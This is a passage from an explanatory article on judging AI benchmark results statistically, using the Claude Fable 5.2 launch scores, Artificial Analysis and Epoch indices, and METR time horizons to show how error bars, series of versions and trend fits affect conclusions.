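A series of versions can provide strong evidence even if no single step does. Suppose six successive versions score 70%, 72%, 74%, 76%, 78% and 80% on the same 500 questions. By the unpaired formula, each 2-point gain has a standard error of almost 3 points and a z of about 0.7, so none of the five releases shows a significant improvement. But the gap between the first and last versions is 10 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Its z is 3.7, and the p-value is about 0.0002. (With Wang's rule for paired comparisons, the z-scores would be about 1 for each step and 5 for the whole series.)

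The gain from first to last is five times as large as a single step, but its standard error is no larger, because it also depends on only two measured scores. If the third version scored too high by chance, its gain over the second would be too large and the fourth version's gain over it would be too small by the same amount, so the two errors cancel when the gains are added. The simple pooled formula would be wrong here because it ignores the resulting correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring steps, and it would give a z of only about 1.6.

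If we assume steady progress, fitting a straight line to all six scores gives a z of about 4.3, slightly stronger evidence of improvement than comparing only the first and last.

The series doesn't show that each version was better than the one before. If every version really is 2 points better, each step still has about a 24% chance of looking like a decline, so we should expect about one apparent decline in five releases. A long series also needs the same precautions against contamination and changed test conditions as a single comparison.

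### Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, along with Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Some comparisons between Fable 5.2 and its predecessor, Fable 5.1, need no significance test. Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and costs 20% less per token, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

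Benchmark scores are harder to judge. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* notes that AI testers use error bars inconsistently, so readers often have to work backwards from the percentages. The table does this for three comparisons with rival models, taken from Franzen's article. The last column gives the number of tasks needed for the gap to be significant by Wang's rule, assuming one attempt per task and scores that are simple pass rates.

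| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Rival | Gap (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | GPT-6 Astra, 42.8% | +6.3 | about 240 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 65.5% | +4.4 | about 430 |
| Business automation | 51.4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9% | −2.5 | about 1,500 |

Few agent benchmarks have 1,500 tasks, so Carbon's lead in business automation could easily be luck. Its lead on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a code change is good enough to merge into a real project, is more convincing. Under the earlier assumption about question noise, attempting each task five times would cut the numbers in the last column by almost two thirds.

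Differences in settings can also affect a comparison. Fable's FrontierCode score comes from a run at "Xhigh" reasoning effort, while Carbon's 41.1% comes from one at medium effort. Fable also scored lower at the maximum setting than at Xhigh, although the maximum setting cost much more. If a developer runs several settings and reports the best one, the reported score will be slightly too high, as it is with the best of several candidates.

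One of the two new Claude models leads on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's launch comparison. If each line were a fair coin flip between Claude and its rivals, a split that uneven would happen less than 1% of the time. But two of the lines come from the same test, Anthropic chose the tests, and several lines have no score for Carbon. The tally is reasonable evidence of a broad lead on tests like these, but weaker evidence than 15 independent results would be.

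Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 shows minimal gains over the company's cheaper Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and large gains on others. On FrontierCode, Fable at high effort scored almost the same as Opus at maximum effort, but cost $6.72 per task instead of $12.82. For a company that pays for each task, that is an improvement even if the true pass rates are equal.

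Opus remains slightly ahead in the head-to-head ranking of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, with an Elo rating of 1,800 against 1,785. The Elo system, which comes from chess, rates each player from the results of pairwise contests. A 15-point lead means winning about 52% of direct contests, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 2,000 independent contests.

EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives both the number of tasks (55) and confidence intervals for AA-3D, a leaderboard for building interactive 3D scenes. Fable's rating is 1,271 (1,246 to 1,297) and Sonnet 5.5's is 1,204 (1,176 to 1,232). The intervals don't overlap, and the gap is about 3.5 standard errors. Opus 5.5's rating of 1,202 is too close to Sonnet's to show which of the two is better. If the intervals account only for chance in individual contests, and not for the choice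 of the 55 tasks, they are too narrow for claim 3 (fresh tasks).

An error bar for each model is also only a rough guide to the gap between two models. Wang points out that the gap between two similar models can be much less noisy than the gap between either of them and a very different model, and one error bar per model can't show both noise levels.

Anthropic also reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. That is impressive even without a significance test, but to credit the progress to this version, someone would have to give Fable 5.1 the same problems, with as much time and help.

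### An average of nine tests

Composite measures combine the results of many benchmarks into one number, most simply by taking a weighted average. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, version 5.0.1 of the firm's Intelligence Index covers nine evaluations, including Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Briefcase. Fable 5.2 scores 65 at maximum effort, and Franzen gives Gemini 4 Carbon's score as 59.

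Averaging across tests reduces noise. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard error of 3 points on each of the nine tests. With equal weights, the gap in the index has a standard error of 3/√9, or 1 point. If one test had half the weight and the other eight shared the rest equally, the standard error would be 1.6 points. In either case, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a 6-point lead but could easily produce a 1-point lead.

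This covers only luck within the nine tests. Choosing or weighting the tests differently could also change the ranking. Artificial Analysis sometimes replaces the tests, so a score of 65 on this version of the index shouldn't be compared with an old model's score on an earlier version. Repeating the index to reduce the noise is expensive and slow, since Fable costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes per task.

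### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models by their average score requires testing them all on the same benchmarks, which is impossible over long periods because old benchmarks become too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this requirement with a method similar to item response theory, which comes from educational testing and estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty together. Candidates who took different exams can then be scored on one scale, as long as the exams are linked by shared candidates or questions. In Epoch's index, whole benchmarks take the place of the questions.

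Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b says how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores, which in the paper were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI.

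In the paper, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-4o has 1.77. On WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning for which the researchers set the difficulty to 0 and the slope to 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% and 85%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.7 and a slope of 4, it would predict 40% and 57%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a gap of 2 percentage points on one benchmark and 17 on another.

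Models have only about seven scores each on average, so small gaps in the index are uncertain. The paper's error bars show how far a value can move before the fit gets 5% worse, so they are not 95% confidence intervals. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units of each other, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The trend is better established. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A change in the trend is harder to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, used the index to estimate that progress at Anthropic had sped up about twofold since October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

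One objection to using a single index is that ability isn't a single number, and Ho and colleagues agree. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified and worse on the image test GeoBench, while some Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues kept the single scale because it is simple and its rankings broadly match users' experience. The objection is serious for comparing versions, because a new version that gained in programming and lost as much in reading images could have an unchanged index.

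Critics also find the numbers hard to interpret. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* gives a score of 2.54 as an example, and adds human results to the scale to make such scores easier to understand. Ho and colleagues suggest comparing the gap between two scores with a familiar one, such as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Others may disagree with the choice of benchmarks, and *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a plan to let users select their own.

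Many of the scores come from outside sources that didn't test every model under the same conditions, which is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a companion post to the paper, calls for comparable scores and describes the method as "just an early attempt".

### METR's time horizon

METR uses a unit that is easier to understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR built the version that it used until May 2026. Software engineers attempted 228 tasks while METR timed them, and each model then attempted the same tasks several times. METR's original method fits a curve for each model:

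log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes. At p = 1/2 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). For instance, if α is 3 and β is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes.

The result for a single recent model can be very uncertain. METR researcher Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the suite had few very long tasks, that the times humans would need for many of them were guesses, and that the model could already do nearly everything in the suite. The estimate for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was also uncertain, at about five hours, which is close to the lower end of that interval. The two estimates alone therefore don't establish which model was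 better, although a task-by-task comparison might.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 15 months of progress. According to the same article, METR's November 2026 update includes much longer tasks and shows some abilities still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

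The doubling time is better established for the same reason that six versions are more informative than two. Suppose METR tests ten models, released at equal intervals over two years, while the true horizon doubles every four months. Each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.9 doublings, about the same as for Opus 4.6. The gap between neighbouring models is half its standard error, but the gap between the first and last is 4.7 times its standard error. A line fitted to all ten estimates gives a 95% confidence interval for the doubling time of about three to six months.

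Errors that all the horizons share affect the doubling time even less. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible systematic errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time could still be biased if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

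A precise doubling time for one period also may not hold for the next. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different objection, that equal ratios of human time don't mean equal progress. When they let the data determine how difficulty rises with human time, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes, and a formula by Ho and colleagues that converts capability scores into horizons gives about 7 minutes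 for GPT-4o. Difficulty hardly changes between those two lengths, so the near-doubling is little evidence of how much better GPT-4o was. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, and the horizon estimates don't use release dates.

More long tasks would narrow the intervals, but such tasks are hard to make. According to a reply in the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post criticising METR's wide intervals, even the existing, incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years. The reply adds that most jobs of 16 hours or more aren't self-contained, so longer test tasks may also be less realistic.

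Progress on tasks that a computer can check may not carry over to work that requires judgment. In METR's November update, as Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the organisation's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of its index. This is consistent with the index, which ranks models against each other, since a model can be better than all its predecessors and still not be good enough for a particular job.
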